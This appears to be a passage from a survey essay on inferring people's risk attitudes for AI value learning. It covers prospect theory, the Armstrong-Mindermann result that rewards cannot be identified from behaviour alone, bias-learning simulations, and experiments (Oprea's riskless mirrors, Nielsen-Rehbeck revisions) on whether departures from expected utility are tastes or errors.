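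However, the speed comes from the list. If Kate has a square-root value function and higher weights, she also takes the lottery in the first question, and the learner wrongly concludes that her value function is a straight line. More questions with a single prize would never correct this error. Cheng and colleagues argue that a well-made list can come close to the truth without containing it, and leave a fuller analysis of the error for later. In the earlier simulation where the agent's true preference was missing from the candidates, the algorithm became certain of an answer that was wrong but close.

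### Acting on what remains

A learner may have to act even when it can't identify the attitude. Lazzati and Metelli observe in a second paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), that most methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the truth. They propose that the learner instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the set.

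Suppose the learner knows only that Kate valued the coin flip at $42, and must choose for her between a sure $10 and a 10% chance of $100. If her utility is curved, she values the lottery at $5.60, so choosing it loses her the equivalent of $4.40. If she instead overweights small probabilities, she values it at $18.60, so choosing the $10 loses her the equivalent of $8.60. The cautious rule therefore favours the lottery, at least if Kate's overweighting should count.

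The rule guards against the worst case but ignores how likely each explanation is, which can be a drawback when the learner has good evidence about people in general. Its advantage is that it also shows how much the learner could lose by acting now. If $4.40 is too much, the learner should ask Kate another question first, and the table shows that one about a 10% chance would be useful.

Researchers have also used prospect theory to train language models, but without trying to measure people's attitudes to risk. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad. It scores each answer as a gain or a loss from a reference point, using an S-shaped curve and no probability weighting. The developers set the shape of the curve and the relative weight of good and bad answers before training,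 so the people who mark the answers don't influence either.

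## Can choice data alone show which departures are mistakes?

Suppose a learner has enough data on Kate's choices between lotteries to predict all of them. The data show that she values money in proportion to its amount and treats a 10% chance as if it were 18.6%, so a 10% chance of $100 is worth $18.60 to her. A program has to choose for her between that lottery and a sure $15. Kate would take the lottery, although it pays only $10 on average. Whether the program should take it for her depends on whether she wants to weight small chances this way or is making a mistake.

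### Three readings of the same choices

On one reading, Kate cares about the chance itself. A small chance of a large prize gives her something to hope for, and she thinks that is worth paying for. On another, she only wants as much money as possible on average, but she misjudges the odds, so a stated 10% chance feels to her like nearly one in five. On a third, she values the act of choosing. She gets satisfaction from picking the lottery when the sure amount is below $18.60 and the sure amount when it is above, and she doesn't care what happens afterwards.

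| Reading | What Kate wants | How she chooses | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weighting is a taste | Money, and the appeal of a small chance | Correctly | Take the lottery |
| The weighting is a misperception | As much money as possible on average | With the wrong odds | Take the $15 |
| The choosing is what counts | To make these choices herself | Correctly | Leave the decision to her |

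The third reading is far-fetched in this pure form, though people do enjoy betting, and many like to decide things for themselves. All three readings predict the same choice at every price. Taking the $15 costs Kate the equivalent of $3.60 if the weighting is a taste, while taking the lottery costs her $5 on average if it is a misperception.

The readings also lead to different choices about more ordinary risks. Kate treats a 50% chance as 42%, so she would take a sure $45 over a coin flip for $100. If she is misjudging the odds, she is being too cautious, and the program should take the coin flip for her. Similarly, with Tversky and Kahneman's median weighting for losses, she would pay up to $170 to insure against a 10% chance of losing $1,000, but a program that treated the weighting as a mistake would pay at most $100.

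A few more observations would not settle the matter. Suppose the learner shows Kate a picture of 100 tickets with the ten winners marked, and she now values the lottery at only $12. If she had misjudged the odds, the picture has partly corrected her. But if she cares about the chance itself, the picture may just have made the lottery look duller, as a change of wording can, and her first answer is as good a guide to what she wants as her second. To prefer the second answer, the learner has to assume, without evidence from her choices, that people choose better after seeing the picture.

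### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a combination of two things. The reward R is a number for each action in each situation, and it measures how much the person wants to take that action there. The planner p is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, false beliefs and biases. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person does in every situation:

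p(R) = π

The learner observes π and tries to infer R. In Kate's case, the weighting function is part of R on the first reading and part of p on the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, so it has nothing more to learn from watching. They then prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof simply uses a planner that produces the given policy whatever the reward is. With that planner, Kate could want to be rich, want to be poor or care only about the weather, and she would still behave as she does.

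This problem differs from the ambiguity that remains even when the learner knows the form of the choice rule. In that case, Lazzati and Metelli showed that observing someone in enough environments can, in principle, reduce the possible utility curves to one. More environments do not help here, because π already covers them all.

Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss also gives Kate little protection when every reward remains possible, though it was useful when only a few explanations of her choices remained. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the program does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

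### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often face data that fit many theories, and they usually prefer the simplest. A planner that ignores the reward looks contrived, so we might expect the same preference to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something, and they point to three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

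- Kate wants nothing. Her reward is zero for every action, and her planner simply contains her policy, like a list of reflexes.
- Kate wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she takes has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Kate wants to avoid what she does. Each action she takes has a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

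Under the first pair, every action is equally good for Kate. Under the second she is perfectly rational, and under the third she is wrong every time. The interpretation that she values the act of choosing is a version of the second pair in which the reward depends on Kate performing the action herself. If the reward came with the action no matter who performed it, the program would copy her.

These pairs are simple because they contain little besides the policy. For any pair that fits Kate's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives her policy. The instruction to do this is short, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy. Suppose the shortest description of her policy takes 1,000,000 bits, the instruction to apply a planner takes 1,000, and turning the policy into one of the degenerate pairs takes another 1,000. Then any pair that fits needs at least 999,000 bits,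 and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,001,000.

A reasonable account of Kate must reproduce her behaviour and also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy does not contain this information about mistakes. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to state how much of each price was error. People can also agree about what someone did and disagree about whether it was a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about what was rational in Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

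Preferring simpler explanations cannot even separate a reward from its opposite. If a planner and a reward fit Kate's behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner act on the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The new pair fits equally well and is only two minus signs longer. So if one explanation of Kate's choices is that she likes money, an almost equally simple one is that she hates money and keeps acquiring it by mistake.

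Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions that behaviour alone does not supply. These are premises about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. They see this as an example of David Hume's argument that describing how things are cannot establish how they ought to be. Because people often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share some normative assumptions.

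### How much does the argument prove?

The theorem about arbitrary rewards proves little on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it uses a planner that nobody would seriously attribute to a person. All inference requires assumptions, so it is unsurprising that inferring rewards from choices does too.

Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that reasonable accounts take longer to describe is a conjecture, which they support with examples but do not prove. It also depends on the language of the descriptions. In a language with a one-symbol name for the reasonable account of Kate, that account would be the simplest. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to languages that, like ordinary programming languages, can briefly express basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum. A language that also had short expressions for "wants", "believes" and "misreads"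 might favour reasonable accounts, but its designer would have put some normative assumptions into it.

However, these objections do not help much in Kate's case. The first two readings of her choices use the same value function and the same weighting function, and differ only in whether the weighting belongs to the reward or to the planner. Neither reading is contrived, and one probably doesn't take much longer to describe than the other in any ordinary language.

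The modest assumption that people mostly do what is good for them would rule out stranger possibilities, such as the one on which Kate hates money, but it would not rule out either of these two readings. Even if Kate misjudges the odds, she makes the right choice whenever the sure amount is below $10 or above $18.60. Both readings therefore fit the assumption, but they lead to different recommendations.

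### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner can infer under weak assumptions. They simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were over- or underconfident about where their next move would take them. Each type also had a version that made random mistakes.

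The learner modelled the person's planning with a neural network and tried to infer both the planner and the rewards. Every version assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. One version was given the true rewards for some tasks and learned the person's biases from those tasks first. Another was given no rewards, but started with a planner trained to imitate perfect behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues compared these versions with learners that kept a fixed assumption about how people plan. They scored each learner by the share of the maximum reward that a program would collect if it pursued the rewards the learner had inferred.

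| Learner | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes logit mistakes | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner with neither form of help | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row predicted actions reasonably well but failed almost completely at inferring rewards. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grid and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the actions of the simulated people who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the learner that started from near-perfect planning. Yet for these people, acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the other learner. It had found a planner and a reward that worked well together, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would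 lead us to expect, but the reward was nearly useless on its own.

So weak assumptions can make a large difference, although the neural network used to learn the biases planned imprecisely. For people who really did plan perfectly, the learner earned 98.1% with an exact planner, compared with about 87% with the learned planners. Overconfidence is the simulated bias closest to Kate's. For overconfident people without random mistakes, the learner that started from near-perfect planning earned 86.7%, slightly less than the 87.5% earned by a learner that assumed perfect planning.

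Shah and colleagues also knew the answer to the question that Kate raises, because they programmed the overconfident people in their simulation to misjudge the odds. A real person who took the same dangerous shortcuts might have misjudged the odds or might enjoy the danger.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biases can even help a learner that accounts for them. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias in small, randomly generated environments, and gave the learner the correct model of each. For seven of the eight, at some strength of the bias, the learner inferred the rewards more accurately than it did from perfectly rational people. The exception was the bias based on prospect theory, which combined loss aversion with a value function that flattens for larger gains and losses.

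Biased behaviour can reveal more about what a person wants than optimal behaviour does, because it can vary more with their preferences. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one is better. If they make logit mistakes with a known β, picking it 73% of the time also reveals how much better it is. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars however much they cared about speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which of four reward functions they had. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, and watching short-sighted drivers gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the reward function.

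But the learner needs a model of the right type of bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated every bias as logit noise, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. When it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often still did much better than with the logit assumption. For Kate, this means that a learner could use a somewhat inaccurate γ if it correctly assumed that she misjudges the odds, but her choices don't show whether she does.

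Chan and colleagues point out that such a learner would be hard to test on real people, because a wrong assumption about people's biases could mislead the experimenters as well as the learner.

### Does accurate prediction escape the problem?

A learner could also predict what people will choose without separating wants from mistakes. Researchers have made good progress on such prediction. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin (2019) reports that the project's full collection contains over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems.

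Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks with different restrictions on how they could use the payoffs and probabilities, then measured how often each network predicted which gamble most people would choose. A network restricted to expected utility, but that learned the best-fitting utility curve, predicted the majority choice on 81.4% of problems. A network restricted to a version of prospect theory did so on 82.3%, and one with no restrictions on 84.8%. The unrestricted network did better mainly because the value it assigned to one gamble could depend on the other gamble.

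Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that reached 84.2% by switching between two utility functions and two weighting functions, depending on the problem. One weighting function takes probabilities at face value, and the other inflates small ones. The model's accuracy is no reason to treat the first as people's real attitude and the second as a lapse, rather than the reverse. The researchers expect that turning their model into a theory of how people should choose will also require human ingenuity.

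High accuracy can also be partly specific to one data set. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared Peterson and colleagues' data, from paid online workers, with choices from laboratory studies. A network adapted to the laboratory choices had a mean squared error about five times as large on the online ones, and networks trained on the online choices also did worse on the laboratory ones. The online workers split more evenly between gambles, including when one was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues could explain more than half of the difference by assuming that some workers guessed and the rest chose with extra noise. This explanation is sensible, but it already includes a judgement about which choices to discount.

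Later models cover much more than gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters, further trained on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. For people whose choices were not in its training data, Centaur gave the choices they made a geometric mean probability of about 64%. The figure was about 57% for specialised models, including one based on prospect theory, and 56% for the original language model. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

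In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a larger data set, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, to show that Centaur's training also improved predictions for tasks not included in that training. But they found that the usual training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting people. They suggest this may be because the assistant training rewards correct answers, which replace the human errors that the original model had learned to reproduce. They also found that telling a model a person's age, gender, education and similar details hardly improved its predictions of that person's choices, so such details would be a poor substitute for Kate's own choices.

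Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data. Models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur on new people in familiar experiments, and larger models did hardly any better. Oh and Gobet suggest that performance there may be close to a ceiling set by the randomness in people's responses. On unfamiliar experiments, larger models still did clearly better. Oh and Gobet add that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

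Suppose these models improved until one could predict every choice Kate would make. The model would then contain her policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner has from the start. It would predict that she takes the lottery over the $15, as all three readings do. This would be recovery in the first sense, prediction, but it would not identify the parameters behind her choices.

It also would not establish what the program should do for her. The program could copy the choice that the model predicts, which is to take the lottery, but this assumes that Kate makes no mistakes worth correcting. That assumption is also normative. Copying is also of little use in decisions that Kate could not make well herself. If the program has to choose among thousands of investments that she doesn't understand, copying a perfect prediction of her choice may be little better than guessing.

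Evidence about how a person decides could help show what they want when their choices alone do not. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her hand will almost certainly win, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but either would explain her decision. If we could observe her thinking and knew what each step stood for, we could conclude that she wanted the money if we saw her working out the odds from the cards.

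In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to learn such a process from choices about which patient should receive a kidney. They limit the possible processes with axioms about how people compare options, and describe these axioms as partly prescriptive. Their model can represent rules of thumb that people report using, such as considering whether a patient has any dependants but ignoring how many. Even if the model recovered that rule exactly, we would still have to decide whether the person thinks the number doesn't matter or ignores it to save effort.

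## Are departures from expected utility tastes or errors?

Kate's choices fit both a taste for long shots and a misreading of the odds, and observing more of the same choices cannot separate the two. Experimenters have therefore looked for other kinds of evidence. Some remove the risk from a lottery and see whether people still value it as if it were risky. If they do, the same habit may also distort their choices between real lotteries. Others show people that their choices break a rule they say they accept, and see what they change.

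### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. Sometimes the set was a lottery, in which the computer would open one box at random and pay out its contents. At other times it was a "deterministic mirror" of the lottery, in which the computer would open all 100 boxes and pay the average, $22.50. The two versions look the same and require people to combine the same numbers, but the mirror carries no risk. A cautious person can reasonably value the lottery at $19, but anyone who prefers more money to less should value the mirror at exactly $22.50.

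The 184 participants in the main online experiment showed what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern with lotteries. They took risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided risks when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. The pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors, even though it is usually explained by probability weighting and mirrors have no probabilities to weight.

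People also seemed loss averse even when they could not lose money. Suppose half the boxes contain a loss of $10 and the other half a gain of $14. The lottery is a coin flip between the two, while the mirror pays a certain $2. On average, people required a gain between 1.5 and 2 times the loss to accept the lottery. They also turned down mirrors that were sure to make them money, and this apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong as with lotteries.

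People who deviated more strongly with lotteries also tended to deviate more strongly with mirrors (the correlation was 0.62). If the patterns came only from attitudes to risk, they should appear with lotteries but not with mirrors, and only 14% of participants behaved that way.

Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, because the results barely changed when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100. He suggests that people avoid the effort of working out how to value the set of boxes and settle for a rough impression. Asking people to state a price, instead of choosing from a list of sure amounts, changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. When 113 students did the task for five times the money, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

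Suppose Kate also values the mirror of her 10% chance of $100, which pays $10 for certain, at $18.60. On Oprea's interpretation, the same shortcut probably produces both valuations. He argues that theories built to explain these patterns should not guide judgements about what is good for people. A program that followed this advice, and had no other evidence that Kate likes long shots, would take the sure $15 for her.

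### Did people understand the mirrors?

A post on the blog Data Colada presents a re-analysis of these data by Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu. Before valuing the lotteries and mirrors, participants answered multiple-choice questions about how each pays, and 75% made at least one mistake. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was its expected value, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. Some participants probably thought the mirrors were lotteries, in which case their valuations of mirrors express their attitudes to risk.

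Others may have answered almost at random, which can also look like probability weighting. Suppose 80% of people value the mirror with 10 full boxes correctly, at $2.50, and the rest pick an amount at random between $0 and $25. Their answers average $12.50, so the overall mean is $4.50, as if people overweighted a small probability. With 90 full boxes, the same behaviour gives a mean of $20.50 instead of $22.50, as if they underweighted a large one. The medians remain correct in both cases.

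Some answers look random or confused. Banki and colleagues found that 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among those who answered every comprehension question correctly, 12.4% still gave incoherent valuations.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the questions were meant to train people, not to test them. The software corrected each mistake before letting anyone continue, and the error rate on the relevant mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Many early mistakes may therefore reflect low effort rather than lasting confusion. He also shows that among people who made no mistakes, the mean valuations of mirrors still follow prospect theory, and about three quarters of deviations from expected value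 go in the direction it predicts. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries remains about as strong in this group.

Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defends the median. Among people without comprehension errors, only about 3% valued the mirror with 10 full boxes at close to the mean, so the mean describes hardly anyone. The direction of the deviations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because random answers would mostly deviate in the direction that prospect theory predicts. If people answered randomly between $0 and $25, nine in ten answers would be too high for the mirror with 10 full boxes and nine in ten would be too low for the mirror with 90. Someone who answers carelessly in one half of an experiment probably does so in the other half too, which would contribute to the correlation.

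Oprea can accept much of this, because he regards careless, low-effort answering as part of what he set out to study. He and his critics still disagree about how far the same carelessness explains the results of other lottery experiments. The critics have better evidence on that point, because incoherent answers were much rarer in the earlier studies.

A later test makes the problem look worse. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that when asked to value mirrors, 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 such boxes, which random answers would do about half the time. Participants who ordered the two sets correctly valued mirrors much closer to their expected values.

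Simple choices avoid some of these difficulties, because random answers push the results towards an even split, not a fourfold pattern. But the evidence from them conflicts. According to Data Colada, Wu found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but not when choosing between mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which simple choices were nearly the same for lotteries and mirrors.

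*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning behind mirrors on the common-ratio effect, with 999 people in its main experiment. In a typical risky task, people chose between a sure $23 and a bag of tickets with an 80% chance of $30. In the matching riskless task, every ticket in the bag paid the same amount, written as 0.8 × $30. Other tasks multiplied the chances by a fifth in the risky version and the payments by a fifth in the riskless version.

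At first, the two kinds of task gave similar results. Cutting the chances lowered the share of people choosing the safer option by 17 percentage points, and the matching change in the riskless tasks lowered it by 14. But the similarity mostly disappeared when people understood that the riskless tasks had no risk. Participants who had to write down what each ticket paid before choosing had an error rate of 11% in the riskless tasks, compared with 24% for those who did so afterwards. The group that wrote the payments down first still showed a common-ratio effect of 15 points with real lotteries. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people had made the same choices in both kinds of task mainly because they mistook the riskless tasks for lotteries.

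The common-ratio effect was also larger when people described a lottery correctly (15 points) than when they made a mistake (8 points), so misreading the payoffs or the odds does not explain it. The effect could still be an error, because people can describe their options correctly and still choose badly. In the riskless tasks, where one option was always better, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described both options correctly.

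### Can a mistake be part of prospect theory?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can misvalue mirrors but denies that this refutes prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, such as people's sensitivity to changes rather than levels, and these principles also apply without risk. They wrote in 1979 that the departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable" consequences. Wakker argues that finding the same pattern in riskless choices therefore supports their account.

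Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "preference". Economists usually mean whatever ranking a person's choices reveal, however unwise, whereas Oprea reserves the word for rankings that should count when we judge the person's welfare. In his reply to Banki and colleagues, Oprea says his results support an old reading of prospect theory, in which the theory describes the shortcuts people take because lotteries are hard to value.

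A learner can therefore keep using prospect theory to predict Kate's choices, whoever is right about mirrors. Wakker and Oprea agree that her weighting of probabilities is probably a poor guide to what is good for her. But Wakker bases this view on the theory's account of rationality, not on the evidence from mirrors, and someone who thinks it reasonable to care about long shots could accept the results of all these experiments without changing their mind.

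### Noisy perception of the odds

If the patterns come from shortcuts, we still need to identify which ones. Oprea describes an account by Khaw, Li and Woodford in which people have a noisy impression of a lottery and adjust it towards what they expected beforehand. In a related account by Enke and Graeber, people who are unsure how to value a lottery stay close to a default answer.

Suppose Kate moves every probability 40% of the way towards 31%. She would then treat a 10% chance as about 18% and a 50% chance as about 42%, close to the weights that explain her choices. She would treat a 90% chance as about 66%, a little below the 71% that the 1992 weighting formula gives.

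This adjustment can be sensible for someone with a noisy impression, because it makes large errors rarer. But a program that reads the odds exactly has no reason to copy it. Bernheim and colleagues call such choices "improvable". Kate may be doing as well as she can with limited effort, but a helper that shares her goals and calculates better could still do better for her.

The account predicts that people who are less sure of their answers will react less to changes in the odds, and so will seem to distort probabilities more. Enke and Graeber tested this by asking people how sure they were that their choices were best, and by making some problems more complex. They concluded that this weak reaction to the odds accounts for much of what looks like probability weighting. Oprea likewise found that, with both lotteries and mirrors, people who doubted their answers showed the fourfold pattern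 and loss aversion more strongly.

If a learner asked Kate how confident she was in each choice and dropped the ones she doubted, it would conclude from her common-ratio choices that her real attitude was more cautious, and further from expected utility, than her choices as a whole suggest. Bernheim and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. People chose the safer option 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50, and 78% of the time otherwise. The common-ratio effect was 19 points in the more confident choices and reversed, at −15 points, in the others.

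People who are sure they chose the right gamble may still report low confidence because they are nervous about the result. In a follow-up with 600 people, Bernheim and colleagues asked about the reasons for low confidence. In risky choices, the reason participants most often rated as most important was that the chosen option might turn out badly (50% of cases). Reasons that suggested a poor decision, such as using a mental shortcut or failing to understand the options, were rated most important in only 22% of cases.

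These findings make low confidence a poor way to identify mistakes, but they do not refute the noise account, because uncertain people may still react too weakly to the odds. It would be more useful to ask Kate whether she understood the options or had thought about what she wanted.

### Letting people think again

When Allais presented his problem to Leonard Savage, a statistician whose own theory of choice requires a form of independence, Savage's choices violated independence, as Allais had predicted. On reflection he changed his answer, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". If most people also changed their answers on reflection, a learner would have good reason to treat violations of independence as errors.

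Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, turned this into an experiment with real payments. They studied six axioms, among them transitivity, independence and these four:

- **Irrelevant alternatives.** Someone who picks a lottery from a set of three should also pick it when one of the other two is no longer available.
- **Stochastic dominance.** If one lottery gives a better chance of reaching every level of payout, a person should choose it.
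- **Branch independence.** If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both should not change the choice. Allais's 100 tickets test this axiom.
- **Consistency.** A person should make the same choice every time they face the same two lotteries.

Participants first saw each axiom as a rule illustrated with coloured circles, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them. For example, if someone chose A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would give them A over C. They accepted the axioms about 85% of the time. They accepted rules that required the opposite of each axiom only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

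Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not. When someone's choices broke an axiom they had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or change nothing. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they left the conflict as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards, but caution against concluding that violations are mistakes in general.

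That overall figure combines six different axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced the published results from the original data and then analysed each axiom separately. They tested whether people were more likely to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite, because some people may change their answers just to make them agree, whatever the rule says. They found that people favoured the axiom for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, but found no reliable difference for independence, branch independence, stochastic dominance or consistency.

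They then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people and found the effect again, though smaller. They have not repeated the test for independence. Only about one person in ten had accepted the opposite rules, so each comparison in the original data relies on a small group. That makes the failure to find a difference for independence weak evidence that none exists, but it does mean that the 47% is not good evidence about independence in particular.

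In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They tested 237 people, mostly students, on stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires people to treat two descriptions of the same odds alike. They classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and changing every choice that broke it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it.

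About a quarter of the cases were either intentional violations or mistakes, and 70% of these were intentional. In another 16%, the person's behaviour was harder to interpret, and in the rest there was no violation. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except stochastic dominance, for which the two were about equally common.

Herweg and colleagues' results still differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's if we exclude people who left their answers in conflict. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people resolved 47 conflicts in favour of the axiom for every 13 they resolved against it, so 78% of the resolved conflicts count as mistakes. The corresponding figure for Herweg and colleagues is 30%.

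### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules that the earlier experiment had included, because a reasonable rule may look better beside an absurd one. Benjamin and colleagues had made this criticism of the earlier design. Herweg and colleagues also called the rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". In their experiment, people accepted the axioms only 61% of the time on average, and branch independence only 40%.

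Herweg and colleagues also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. In this example, a random draw determines which column pays:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is better by stochastic dominance. Yet someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that the second would have paid €30. A person who expects to regret that may prefer the second even after seeing its worse odds. It is less surprising that people stand by choices that break an axiom if their reasons are this easy to see.

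The rules for counting mattered too. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it, which left out people who had rejected the axiom. Herweg and colleagues let everyone revise, and showed all the choices that concerned an axiom together. But under their definition, someone who rejects an axiom, breaks it and then changes nothing counts as having broken it on purpose. Some of these people may have rejected the axiom only because they like to choose for themselves, and changed nothing because that was easiest. The 70% probably partly reflects inertia, just as the 47% may partly reflect a wish to please the experimenters.

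We can learn little about independence itself from either figure, because Herweg and colleagues tested only branch independence. Humphrey and Kruse studied independence more directly, in experiments that Herweg and colleagues describe. After people had chosen in problems like Allais's, those who had broken the axiom read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. In one experiment with 147 participants, the share who broke the axiom was about 41% both before and after they read the arguments.

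The total stayed stable even though many people switched. Just over half of the people who read the argument for the axiom switched to obeying it, while 36% of those who read Allais's argument switched to his pattern. Among people who broke the axiom, choices in Allais's direction were at first about as common as choices in the opposite direction, but after the reading they outnumbered them by 50 to 11. Nobody read both arguments, so the experiment does not show what people would choose after reading both.

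Benjamin and colleagues found more support for independence. According to Herweg and colleagues, Benjamin's group showed people simple and compound versions of the same choice, first separately and then together. In the common-ratio problem, for example, the simple version might offer a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. The compound version would offer a 25% chance to play on, and then either a sure $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. When people saw that their answers to the two versions conflicted, they revised them on average in the direction that independence requires. In several other experiments, people who could revisit their earlier choices, without being taught an axiom, also moved closer to expected utility.

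So people seem more willing to follow independence when they see two versions of one problem side by side, and less willing when someone gives them a reason to care about certainty or regret. Bayle and colleagues suggest another explanation for the weak results on independence: people fail to notice violations involving compound lotteries even when the experimenter points them out. If so, many of the uncorrected violations are still mistakes. Their explanation cannot account for all the evidence, though, because the people who switched to Allais's pattern had just read an argument about the choices in front of them.

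### What a learner can correct

Errors about plain sums of money are the safest for a learner to correct. If Kate values 90 boxes of $25 each below 10 of the same boxes, or pays $18.60 for a guaranteed $10, she has misunderstood something, and the learner needs to assume only that she prefers more money to less. Correcting choices that depend on irrelevant alternatives is nearly as safe. If Kate picks one pension fund from a list of three but rejects it when one of the others is removed, she would probably want to know, and a new experiment supports earlier evidence that people correct such choices.

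Violations of transitivity are less clearly errors. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment tended to correct them, but those in Herweg and colleagues' experiment more often kept them when the lotteries gave them a reason to expect regret. A learner could treat an intransitive choice as a probable mistake and check with Kate before overruling her. Some students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment deliberately varied their answers to repeated questions, and they would not want a program to make those answers consistent.

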